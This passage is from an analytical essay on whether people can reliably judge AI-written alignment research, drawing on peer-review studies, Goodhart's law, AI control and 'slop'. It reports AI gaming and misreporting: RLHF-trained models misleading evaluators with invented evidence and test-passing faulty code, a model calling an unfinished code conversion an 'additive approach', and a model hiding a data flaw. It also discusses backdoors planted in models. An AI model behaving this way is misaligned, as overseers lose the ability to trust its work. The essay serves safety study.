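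Leike concedes part of this in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He calls it an open question how much easier judging is than producing without feedback from the real world. A developer who suspects that an AI system's code contains an attack cannot safely run it to find out, and rewriting the code from scratch might be easier than finding a well-hidden flaw in it. A malicious system could also plant a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour, in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who did not know this was possible would miss it. So the principle is least likely to hold when the work is dangerous to test and its producer may be hostile. This weakens the case for premise 4 much more than for premise 1.

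### Finding a flaw and finding none

Much of the hope for AI-assisted review depends on people's ability to check a reported flaw. If an assistant reports that a program crashes when its input is an empty list, the programmer can run it on an empty list, and a crash proves that the flaw exists. No single test can confirm a report that the program has no bugs, because that claim covers every possible input.

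Once someone points out that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, for example, anyone can confirm by multiplying that it is not prime. Failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that a number is prime unless people know how thorough the search was. With a standard test such as Miller–Rabin, people can calculate how likely it is to miss a number that is not prime. Each round exposes an odd non-prime number with a probability of at least 3/4, so such a number survives 20 independent rounds less than once in a trillion times. Leike is willing to accept the results of such tests as evidence because people can understand why they work. But if an AI system writes code that depends on a number being prime and can offer only its own intuition that it is, he would have the developer throw the code away, even though the intuition may be right. He admits that this could waste much good work, but thinks the waste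 may not matter much in automated alignment research, which does not have to compete with other systems in a market.

There is no figure like that 3/4 for reviewers of research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all papers have a serious flaw, and that a reviewer never reports a flaw that isn't there. If she catches 80% of serious flaws and finds none in a particular paper, the chance that it has one falls from 50% to about 17%. If she catches only 10%, it falls to about 47%, so her clean report is almost worthless, though it might read the same as in the first case. Developers can estimate what share of flaws a reviewer catches by planting some in existing work and counting how many she finds, and Leike proposes a controlled trial of this kind. But the estimate only holds for flaws similar to the planted ones.

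In the same talk, Leike says assisted review could deliver all the alignment research that has no flaws people could confirm if someone pointed them out. That would be a lot of research, but the review would still miss flaws that nobody points out and any that people cannot confirm even when told about them. Leike says a core difficulty is knowing whether people could confirm a given proposal's flaws.

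Two examples bear on whether people can confirm a flaw once they hear of it. A sceptic of delegation cited jury trials, whose notorious unreliability suggests that jurors often cannot confirm a flaw in a lawyer's case even when the opposing lawyer points it out. A defender of delegation replied with the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something malicious. He had looked at some of the results and thought that lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. He said he knew of no attack that took significant time or expertise to recognise as plausible. The contest is encouraging for software, where someone can settle an argument about a vulnerability by exploiting it. Jury trials seem a better comparison for conceptual research, because in both, neither side can test an argument by running it.

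### Human proposals have the same problem

Leike's main reply to all these doubts is that, if they were justified, human research would face the same problem. Every developer would have to work out how to align AI independently, because nobody who had done so could convince the others, a prospect he finds strange as well as grim.

Human researchers do persuade one another, sometimes with good reason, and if they never could, giving up on AI assistance would not save the field. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that people cannot judge alignment research at all, but it does not show that they can judge an AI system's proposals as well as a colleague's. Commenters on *A minimal viable product for alignment* pointed out that a human proposal may contain honest mistakes, but its author is unlikely to have selected it for looking secure while being unsafe. Wentworth added that human authors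 can observe some of the thinking that led to their proposals and can help others follow it. He expected that an AI system could more easily fake a line of reasoning that people can follow than actually reason that way.

The invented figures in the table show how much this can matter. If half of human proposals are good, and evaluators accept 80% of good work and 20% of bad work, then 80% of what they approve will be good. If they apply the same standards to an AI system whose proposals are good only 10% of the time, about 31% of what they approve will be good. They could not have foreseen this drop from their success with human research.

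One commenter suggested avoiding the problem by training a model to imitate existing human alignment research instead of rewarding it for high ratings. If the model really had learned to imitate honest researchers, evaluators would face roughly the kinds of error they already face. The developer would lose some of the gain from training on reward, but the commenter thought imitation alone could still speed up the research substantially.

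## How well experts judge research in practice

Studies of how well experts judge work in machine learning and medicine give some idea of whether premise 1 could hold for alignment research. Some measure agreement, which is how often evaluators reach the same verdict on the same work, and others measure accuracy, which is how often the verdict is right. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) illustrates the difference with two imaginary committees that both choose papers by counting their references. The committees would agree every time but still judge badly.

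Disagreement between evaluators limits how accurate they can be on average. When two committees give opposite verdicts on a paper that has a right verdict, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20 papers out of 100, they have made at least 20 errors in 200 verdicts, an average error rate of at least 10%. The rate could be far higher, because both may be wrong on many of the 80 papers they agree on. High agreement therefore doesn't show that evaluators are accurate, and measuring their accuracy requires knowing the right verdicts from another source.

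### Two committees for the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, have twice measured how often their reviewers agree. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the selection of papers, randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and had two separate committees review each one. Of the 166 papers that went through the whole process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other one accepted.

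Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, using 882 papers from the 2021 conference, without telling the committees. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), and on average each rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much. The papers counted as agreements include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on about 27%.

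Many of these splits were harmless. The organisers asked the senior reviewers about the split decisions and received answers on 99 papers. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and the committees had no real disagreement. If borderline verdicts count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work, and the other had missed it. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. Reviewers conceded in only 7% of the answers that the other committee had made the right decision.

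Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores from 2014 to estimate why scores differed. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general tendency to score high or low, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. So once they had corrected for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of the remaining variation came from reviewers' individual opinions of the paper.

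Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part of reviewers' scores the paper's objective quality, though it would also contain any bias that all the reviewers have. Adding reviewers reduces only the effect of individual opinion, and each extra reviewer reduces it by less. In their simulation, a second committee with three reviewers per paper would repeat a little over 60% of the first committee's acceptances. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews at ICLR, another machine learning conference. Its simulation, with three reviewers per paper, matches the 23.0% of papers on which the NeurIPS organisers found that two committees disagreed in 2021.

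The committees agreed least about which papers were best. At NeurIPS 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for talks and other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that these choices also depend on how many people a paper would interest. The low agreement is still discouraging for a developer who wants to get the best possible research from a model, because the developer needs evaluators who can tell excellent work from good work.

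Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence also compared the reviewers' scores with the number of times other researchers had cited each paper. They found no significant correlation among the 414 accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among 680 rejected papers that they managed to trace (0.22). They conclude that the reviewers could recognise poor papers but could not pick out the good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Citations are only a rough check on the reviewers' accuracy, because they measure influence, and an influential paper can be wrong.

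Empirical alignment research uses much the same methods as NeurIPS papers, so its reviewers probably agree about as often. But the NeurIPS committees had a different job from a developer's evaluators. They had to fill a programme with about a quarter of the submissions, chosen partly for novelty and interest, and had limited time for each paper. A developer mainly needs to know whether a result is sound, and could pay people to spend weeks on it. The experiments are good evidence that a single round of ordinary peer review would make a poor training signal, but weaker evidence about what a careful evaluator could do.

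### Papers with planted errors

Two trials in medicine measured reviewers' accuracy more directly by deliberately adding errors to papers. In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ, a medical journal, was about to publish. The 221 reviewers who sent reports, 53% of those asked, commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

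The researchers hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Neither step affected how many weaknesses the reviewers found. But reviewers who did not know who had written the paper had about half the odds of recommending rejection, although the margin of error was wide enough to include almost no effect. If this difference is real, knowing the source changed the reviewers' verdicts without helping them find errors. Knowing that an AI system wrote a paper may similarly bias evaluators for or against it.

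*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial, which randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to a control group and sent them three papers. Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of peer review. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a slight effect.

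Reviewers may stop listing errors once they have found enough to reject a paper, so the averages could understate what they noticed. But reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a basic fault in which researchers do not assign patients to treatments by chance. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

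These figures provide an estimate of the share of serious flaws that a reviewer catches, which the previous section had to make up. Suppose again that half of all papers have a serious flaw. If a reviewer who catches 30% of such flaws finds none in a paper, the chance that it has one falls only from 50% to about 41%. If three such reviewers all found nothing, the chance would fall to about 26%, provided they miss flaws independently. They probably don't, because the same error was the easiest to find in all three of Schroter's papers. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, extra reviewers will mostly find the easy ones again.

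Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve peer reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emailing reviewers a reminder to use a reporting checklist probably makes little or no difference to how completely authors report their work. Giving reviewers a narrower job seems more promising. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers with an online checklist tool were more accurate than journals' usual process at noticing when reports of clinical trials left out necessary information. That is easier than noticing that a trial is unsound, because the checklist lists what to look for.

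Alignment reviewers can often rerun an experiment, whereas medical reviewers cannot repeat a clinical trial. So the medical figures may understate how often alignment reviewers would catch flaws that a second run would expose. But alignment reviewers may do worse than those figures suggest on new kinds of flaw. Many medical reviewers missed biased randomisation even though their field has known about it for decades, and alignment researchers have had much less time to learn which mistakes their experiments are prone to.

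### Ideas before and after the experiment

Another way to test judgement is to check people's forecasts. Researchers, or traders in a betting market, can predict whether a published finding will replicate before anyone repeats the study. This gives a clear right answer. For alignment research, however, it would cover only part of what an evaluator needs to know, because a misread result can replicate perfectly, as with the probe that had learned to recognise the con man.

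Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested a kind of forecast that matters more to a developer choosing among AI-written proposals. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas for novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness, without knowing which came from people and which from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the new study, Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out 43 of these ideas, 19 by people and 24 by the AI agent. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics and did not say where an idea had come from.

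The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, also blind to the source, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
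|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone had tried the ideas, reviewers rated the AI agent's ideas significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After people had tried them, the AI ideas' scores fell by one to two points, significantly more than the human ideas' scores did, and ended slightly lower. This final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. It is significant on every measure except novelty when each review counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

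The written reviews suggest why the scores moved. Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, and that this was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed weak comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs, which the earlier reviewers had almost entirely missed. In six of the AI projects, the researchers had used automatic scoring instead of an expensive study with human participants, and this change might have made the results less impressive. Si and colleagues left those six out and still found the larger drop in the AI projects' scores.

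The first ratings also ranked individual ideas badly, which the averages don't show. In most cases, Si and colleagues found only a weak correlation between an idea's scores before and after the experiment. For excitement about the AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. A developer who funded the proposals rated most exciting would have done no better than one who chose at random, and might have done worse.

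The AI model in this study is old, and the ideas were all about new ways of prompting language models, so the results are weak evidence of how good current systems' ideas are. The evidence about the reviewers should stay relevant for longer. It is encouraging for empirical alignment research, because evaluators can wait for the results before they judge. Conceptual research may have no such results, so someone reading an argument that a future model will not scheme is in much the same position as the reviewers who had only the proposals.

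### When the judges know the question best

In the studies so far, evaluators usually judged papers on questions they had not worked on. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used better informed judges. The study took the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit, and could not find the answer online. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

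One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for making predictions from tables was prepared for. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agent's paper on personas received a 2 and its paper on tables a 1. Both reviewers were confident.

The two reviewers objected mainly to the reasoning and the choice of evidence. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought the agent appeared to have hand-picked the traits it studied and used a weak measure that might be circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, said the agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal existed. He also recognised that the paper added little to earlier work. An evaluator can make these objections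 from a close reading, but it helps to have spent months on the same question. Both reviewers also complained that the writing made it hard to tell what mattered.

AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents that wrote the papers could use several AI reviewing tools and a second agent that saw only the finished paper. This second agent never recommended acceptance, although its verdicts were usually milder than the experts'. It listed the most serious faults alongside many trivial ones. The writing agents treated them all as equally important and mostly responded by adding caveats. One of the outside tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and the writing agents gave its opinion too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything, because both papers were poor.

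The same doubt applies to the human reviewers. They rejected both bad papers, but two cases are little evidence of how often they would accept a bad paper, and no evidence of whether they would accept a good one. They knew an AI system had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, along with the core team's known scepticism about runaway self-improvement by AI. A second test on the tables question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced similar failures, so the poor quality was probably not specific to one system.

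The papers' flaws were also fairly easy to see. Kirgis and colleagues looked through the agents' records and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more convincing. If anything, the agents gave up their more marketable claims too readily. The reviewers were therefore judging honest, clumsy work, and we can't tell from this whether they would have done as well if the agents had been trained to win their approval.

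Blind review would have hidden the source from reviewers, but Kirgis and colleagues distrust it because reviewers have only a few hours and often lack the right expertise, and because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. In one earlier project, developers submitted three AI-written papers for blind review at a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Such a success could be misleading. If reviewers accepted 10% of bad papers, a developer who submitted 20 bad papers would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

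None of these studies tested experts on a large set of alignment papers without telling them who had written each. The study by Si and colleagues comes closest. It included six safety projects, some on defences against attacks on language models, and the reviewers did not know that four of the ideas came from an AI system. But six projects are too few to estimate how well reviewers judge safety research, and nobody had planted flaws in them or otherwise established which were sound. Kirgis and colleagues included a paper on personas that is close to alignment research, but its reviewer knew where it came from. Chen and colleagues compared human and AI ideas on measured alignment failures, which tested the ideas but not anyone's judgement of them.

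A more informative study would give reviewers a mixture of human and AI papers on alignment, some with planted flaws and some that other teams had already reproduced. The organisers could then calculate how much of the good and bad work reviewers accept. This is possible today for empirical research. For conceptual research, the organisers could plant errors of logic or false claims about the literature, but they would struggle to find papers whose main conclusion is known to be true.

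### Disagreement among alignment researchers

Carlsmith observes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, and he counts this as a reason to doubt that they can evaluate an AI system's work. Where the question has a right answer, the disagreement means that some of them are wrong. If half the field thinks a research programme is worthless and the other half thinks it essential, at least half have misjudged it.

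But one group might still judge very well, and a developer would again struggle to identify it. Asking the researchers will not help, since each group will recommend itself, and a vote would only show which group is larger. If the groups made different predictions about experiments, the results could gradually show whose judgement to trust, at least on questions of that kind.

Some of the disagreement may be about qualities other than soundness. Two researchers can agree that a probe separates honest from dishonest answers in an experiment but disagree about whether probes will work on much more capable systems. Their judgement of the experiment may be good enough to use as a reward even if their prediction about probes is not. NeurIPS reviewers combined rigour, clarity, originality and significance into a single score. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers weighted these qualities differently,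 and recommend scoring them separately. A developer could then train a model only on the qualities that evaluators judge consistently, but someone else would have to decide which research is worth doing.

Disagreement is also common where nobody would say that judgement is impossible. In a survey of people who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021, summarised by Beygelzimer and colleagues, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better, even though they knew the papers well. So disagreement among alignment researchers would be alarming only if it were much greater or of a different kind.

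Disagreement among alignment researchers may well come from schools of thought rather than individual taste. Adding reviewers gives a steadier average when they differ only in taste, but when they belong to different schools, the average depends on how many come from each. Suppose one school gives a proposal 8 out of 10 and another gives it 3. A panel with 60% of its members from the first school will give it an average of 6, and a panel with 40% will give it 5, however large the panels are. The dispute between Christiano and Wentworth over whether solutions are generally easy to check looks more like a difference between schools, because they have different expectations of how AI systems' research will turn out and neither regards the other's view as a matter of taste.

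A developer could avoid the problem by choosing evaluators who think alike, whose scores would look reassuringly consistent. Cortes and Lawrence warn against this kind of consistency, arguing that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that no type of paper is always rejected for the same bad reason. The argument also applies to acceptance. A flawed line of research that appeals to one school may pass every time if the whole panel belongs to that school, while a mixed panel will sometimes include a reviewer who is hostile to it.

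## Work optimised to convince its judges

A developer who selects or trains on evaluators' scores does something close to writing thousands of versions of a paper and submitting the one most likely to get past its particular reviewers. Nobody did this with the NeurIPS and BMJ papers. Premise 2 is that evaluators can still tell good work from bad when a developer optimises for their scores. The main reason to doubt it is Goodhart's law, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

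### The best of 1,000

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 research proposals, and an evaluator gives each one the score s = q + e, where q is the proposal's true quality and e is her error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This makes her a fairly good judge, since her scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality and she is as likely to underrate a proposal as to overrate it.

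The developer keeps the proposal with the highest score. The variances of q and e add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* puts the largest of 1,000 normal draws at about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, which makes the winning score about 4.6. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average. The winner is about 2.3 units better than an average proposal, and the evaluator has overrated it by another 2.3. This happens even though nobody tried to fool her, because picking the highest score favours proposals she happens to overrate.

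Selection still helps a lot, since a proposal of that quality is better than about 99% of the others. But anyone who treats the winning score as the proposal's actual quality will badly overestimate it. Suppose a proposal is safe to rely on only if its quality is at least 4. The winning score will exceed 4 about 90% of the time, but the winner's quality will reach 4 only about 1% of the time. The evaluator could correct for this by halving her scores, if she knew how large her errors were.

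Writing more proposals improves the result slowly. The judge's top pick from a million would have a quality of about 3.4. Making the judge less accurate has a larger effect. If her errors were three times as spread out, her top pick from 1,000 would be only about 1 unit better than average.

### When harder selection stops helping

In this example, choosing from more proposals always gives the developer a better one. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) explains why this result depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Fewer than 1% of draws that are at least 4 standard deviations above the average are more than 5 above it. A very high score therefore usually comes from fairly high quality combined with a fairly large error, because an extreme value of either would be much less likely.

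Other distributions have heavy tails, meaning the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³, about half of the errors above 4 are also above 5. If errors have a heavy tail and quality does not, each of the highest scores comes mostly from one very large error, and the work that receives it is ordinary.

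A cruder example shows how the gain can shrink. Suppose 1 proposal in 1,000 happens to contain an argument so persuasive to the same evaluator that she adds 20 points, whatever the proposal's quality. The highest-scoring of 10 proposals will then have an average quality of about 1.1, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 1.6. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 will average only about 1.0, compared with 2.3 without such arguments, because there is a 63% chance that at least one proposal contains one. With far more proposals, average quality would start to rise again, because the evaluator would be choosing among several that all got the extra 20 points.

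When errors are heavy-tailed, though, there is usually an even larger error to find, and the gain from selecting high-scoring work can disappear completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for cases where quality and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of work scoring above it falls back to the average of all work.

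El-Mhamdi and Hoang separate a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. When the measure's errors are normally distributed, they find only a very weak effect. When the errors follow a power law (such as 1/x³) and have a thicker tail than quality does, higher scores can go with lower quality among the top-scoring work. As a rough guide for such cases, they suggest that even a measure with a 0.99 correlation with the true goal may not be safe for selecting less than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

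In the first illustration, the developer could usefully pick the top 0.1% even though the evaluator had a correlation of only 0.71. So an evaluator's accuracy on ordinary work is a poor guide to how hard a developer can select on her scores. That depends on her rarest and largest errors, which a study of a few hundred papers would probably miss.

The same problem can arise in training. When developers train a model on a reward, they usually subtract a penalty from it if the model moves far from the original. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over possible answers of P log(P/Q), where P is the trained model's probability of giving an answer and Q is the original model's. Developers hope the reward stays accurate as long as the model does not change much.

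Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A model could answer as before almost all the time, but with a small probability c/t give an answer whose reward exceeds a very large number t. This adds roughly c to the average reward. The penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows, because the original model already gave such answers often enough that making them slightly more common adds little to it. The average reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the average quality of the model's work hardly changes. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty does raise quality.

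The three researchers do not claim that training would necessarily find such a model. They also tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. That is reassuring about those models, which were small and scored short texts, but it is weak evidence about the errors people make when judging research. Capping the score would also help, since an evaluator who can give at most 10 points can't overrate anything by 20. But many proposals might then get full marks, and the developer would still need to know how much bad work evaluators accept.

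A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that a proposal's quality and the error in its rating are unlikely to be independent. A smart expert may judge ordinary alignment proposals well, but if a proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, her rating no longer tracks its quality in the usual way, and the reviewer doesn't expect the resulting error to behave like random noise. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concedes that more ambitious plans are probably also harder to evaluate, though some very good ones, such as formal proofs, may be easier. Without independence, the selected work can be worse than a random pick, even if the evaluator's errors average zero. The mathematics therefore shows what can happen when work is selected by its ratings, but not which case applies to alignment research.

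### Good physics and bad alignment research

People often use the word "slop" for AI-written work that looks good but is wrong or empty. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth argues that disaster is most likely to come from slop rather than from scheming. In his scenario, a company uses an early powerful system to work out how to align superintelligence. The system produces a solution that looks fine, and the company's researchers go ahead with it because they cannot test it on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's life.

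He compares this to searching online for pictures of baby peacocks. Many results are AI-generated images of cute little birds with fanned-out tails, which real chicks do not have. Someone who has never seen a real chick can't tell which pictures are fake, and somebody has to look at a real one to find out.

One reader asked whether developers would notice the problem by testing their systems on questions that are easy to check. The reader argued that a system can clearly do better than slop if it solves old puzzles in physics or biology and makes surprising predictions that come true. Wentworth replied that he expects the same systems to make real breakthroughs in other fields and produce slop in alignment. He argued that questions that are hard to check differ systematically from those that are easy to check, so skill at one kind may not carry over to the other. He also argued that training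 rewards work that appeals to evaluators' predictable biases wherever such work scores better than good work. He thought the pattern was already visible, since AI systems did best in mathematics and programming competitions and worse as checking became harder. He added that strong AI probably needs another major change of method, which would make extrapolating from current systems less reasonable.

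His argument allows that a developer could test for slop directly, but he expects such tests to go wrong. A researcher may devise a clever test of whether the system is solving hard problems in general but end up measuring something else, which happens easily in a field that nobody understands deeply. The probe that learned to recognise a con man instead of a lie would be a small example.

Another reader argued that a system at least as good at alignment research as the reader himself would know when it was writing slop, and would have to think about the researchers' psychology to convince them the work was good. Wentworth disagreed, saying that a language model trained only to predict text might produce excellent research with one prompt and slop with another, because the second prompt leads it to predict what less competent people would write. It could do this without considering what a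 better researcher would say or what would fool anyone. He also saw no reason why training would make a system try to prevent slop if doing so does not earn a higher reward.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, agrees with much of this in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). When he asked models of the time for new proofs, he got arguments that looked plausible but assumed what they were supposed to prove. It took him longer to find the flaws in the newer models' proofs, and he concluded that the models were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming correct. His experience is weak evidence about how good AI systems are at mathematics now. A program can also check a proof, though not an argument about a future system's goals.

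A commenter on Demski's post replied that an AI system that produces slop simply doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for improving itself should fail too, so it couldn't help build a superintelligence. The commenter also thought it hardly matters whether such a system gives a wrong solution or says that it doesn't know, because people will build superintelligence anyway.

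Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether an idea improves a system in the short term, and discard it if it doesn't, but cannot easily test its long-term effects. He described a programmer who called a new AI development tool magic after a few simple examples, then lost enthusiasm over several hours of use, realising that it mainly worked on the sort of examples people try first. Demski expects later systems to keep people impressed for days, then weeks, and eventually months or years.

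His answer explains why a system could be useful for improving AI and still mislead people about safety. It also usefully separates research by whether it has quick, reliable tests, since some alignment research has them and some capabilities research does not. The commenter's last point seems right about a company determined to go ahead whatever its system advises. But for a company that would stop, a system that says "I don't know" is much safer than one that makes a convincing mistake.

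Some people who work on AI control, which means getting useful work safely out of models that may be scheming, think slop falls outside their field. One of them replied to *The Case Against AI Control Research* that getting useful research from a model that isn't scheming is not a control problem. On that view, control research could succeed completely without testing premise 2.

### Errors that reviewers do not expect

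Bowkis and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to Wentworth's and give several reasons why reviewers may find errors harder to spot in AI research than in human research. The first, already given above, is that optimising for approval leaves in the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss.

AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file's name, it can infer what the test is for, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it does not scheme. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. It is easy to correct once someone notices it, but subtler leaks are possible because models can sometimes identify a text's author from clues that people miss.

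The amount of research is a further difficulty. Agents can produce far more work than people can, which means more errors in total and more pressure on reviewers to hurry. If agents also begin to design the measures by which developers judge alignment methods, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later work that optimises for it. (Errors that many papers share cause separate trouble when someone has to combine them.)

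Aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people cannot follow. A system might use concepts unlike any that people have, or rules of thumb learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers could then neither find an error nor confirm that there was none.

Of these problems, arguments beyond human understanding will matter later, with more advanced systems, and a developer could refuse to rely on them, though it would lose any useful work that depended on them. Unfamiliar mistakes should become less of a problem as reviewers learn what to look for, especially if one system makes the same mistake repeatedly. Optimisation for approval is more troublesome because once reviewers learn to penalise one kind of mistake, further training favours the kinds they still miss. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, so their argument is mainly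 a prediction about harder tasks.

### How training on approval affected evaluators

The clearest experiment on this comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. Some models answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Another wrote short programs to solve set problems. Both tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could measure the evaluators' mistakes.

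For the reading task, they trained models on two rewards, one that imitated people's ratings of arguments about such passages and one that imitated the general preferences of people chatting with AI systems. For programming, they had too few human judgements to imitate. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten.

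After training, the models were correct barely more often, but evaluators approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table shows how often evaluators accepted the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
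| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading models supported wrong answers with more believable invented evidence, argued more consistently and made subtler errors of reasoning. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier version, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The evaluators who checked the trained model's programs spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

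Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward that measured whether the answer was correct. These models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, caused the problem.

Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues tested them with a kind of probe used to detect deliberate deception. That kind of probe had been nearly perfect at recognising bad code from a model that researchers had trained to write it on purpose, but it did little better than guessing on the models that had only learned to win approval.

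The study is weaker evidence about expert reviewers. The readers had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and they accepted over 40% of wrong answers even before the models were optimised. So the experiment shows that optimisation made poor judges worse, but not that it would mislead good ones. The models were also tiny by current standards. A more capable model might find correct answers more easily, which would leave less to gain from misleading judges, or it might be better at convincing them.

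### Overselling and cheating in 2026

More recent evidence comes from people using much stronger models on real work. Ryan Greenblatt based his April 2026 complaint about overselling mostly on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. His impression was that AI systems were improving faster at making their work seem good than at making it good, especially on tasks that are hard to check.

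In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It added new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still used the old code, and the model described the result as an "additive approach". In another case, a model built a set of multi-step questions that gave away one of the intermediate answers. When it was asked to show some of the data, it presented a neat sample and mentioned no problem, but it pointed out the flaw immediately when asked whether it noticed any issues.

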